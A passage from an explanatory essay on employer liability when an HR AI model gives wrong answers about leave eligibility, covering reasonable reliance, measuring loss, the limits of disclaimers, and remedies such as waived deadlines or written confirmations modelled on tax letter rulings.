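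Reasonable reliance may be the hardest element for an employee to prove. An employer could point out that staff can read the policy on the intranet and have signed a statement that the policy governs. The employee could answer that the employer supplied the assistant so that staff wouldn't have to search the policy.

The loss would also depend on what the employee would have done with the right answer. The Canadian tribunal said that compensation should put a person in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Suppose a direct employee with 11 months' service and an agency worker both hear that they can take 16 weeks' leave, and find out too late that they can't. The direct employee could have started the leave a few weeks later and received 10 weeks at full pay, so the wrong answer may have cost them all 10 weeks' pay. The agency worker was never eligible, so on the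 same principle they could claim only for what they spent or gave up because of the answer, such as another job they turned down.

Timing matters for similar reasons. Cauble notes that people are most easily harmed by relying on tax guidance while they are still planning. An employee who asks about leave before agreeing dates with a partner can plan around a correct answer. Someone who asks after the leave has ended may be disappointed by the correct rule, but they didn't take the leave because of the answer.

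### What a disclaimer changes

Many employers will want to add a warning such as this:

> AI answers may contain mistakes. Check the policy before you act.

The warning makes clear that the policy outranks the answer, so the employer can argue that relying on the answer alone was unreasonable. It is unclear how far that argument would succeed. The tribunal said that Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the website was accurate, and a prominent warning might have supplied one. But the tribunal wasn't persuaded by a link to the right page, and a general instruction to check the policy requires the same double-checking. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the case doesn't show whether a written exclusion of liability would have worked.

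The warning changes much less for employees. It appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help them tell which ones to check. Participants in the HR experiment had a similar warning and the document in front of them, and some still copied wrong answers. New York City's chatbot contradicted its own warning. A warning can also be incomplete. Blank and Osofsky found that the tax assistant described its answers as not being "written advice", but it didn't explain that users couldn't hold the agency to them.

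A specific warning is more useful:

> This answer assumes that you have 12 months' continuous service and are not an agency worker. If either is wrong or you aren't sure, ask HR before you make plans.

This protects the employer at least as well, and it gives the employee the missing conditions. It works only if HR has listed the conditions in advance.

For the safety rule, showing employees the procedure itself is a better precaution than adding a disclaimer under the chat window. No disclaimer is enough, however it is worded, because winning a claim can't undo the injury of a technician who opens a live machine, and a disclaimer doesn't generally relieve an employer of its duties under safety law.

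An employer can also agree to bear some of the cost of a wrong answer. Cauble considers it untenable to let taxpayers keep a tax break that the law doesn't give them, because others in the same position would pay more. An employer has more freedom with its own leave policy and could honour a wrong answer, but this would be similarly unfair to colleagues who had read the policy correctly, because they would get less than those who had asked the assistant. Forgiving a missed deadline is cheaper and fairer, since the employee gets only what a correct answer would have secured. The leave rule lets HR waive the notice period only when a child arrives early, so the employer would need to add a sentence that also allows a waiver when a wrong answer made the notice late.

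For expensive decisions, employees need an answer they can hold the employer to. The US tax agency offers something like this in its letter rulings. A taxpayer sets out the relevant facts, pays a fee and receives a written decision on how the tax rules apply. The taxpayer can generally rely on that decision if the facts were complete and accurate. An HR department could do the same without the fee. The assistant would collect the employee's start date, contract type and planned dates, and an HR officer would confirm the leave in writing before the employee committed to anything.
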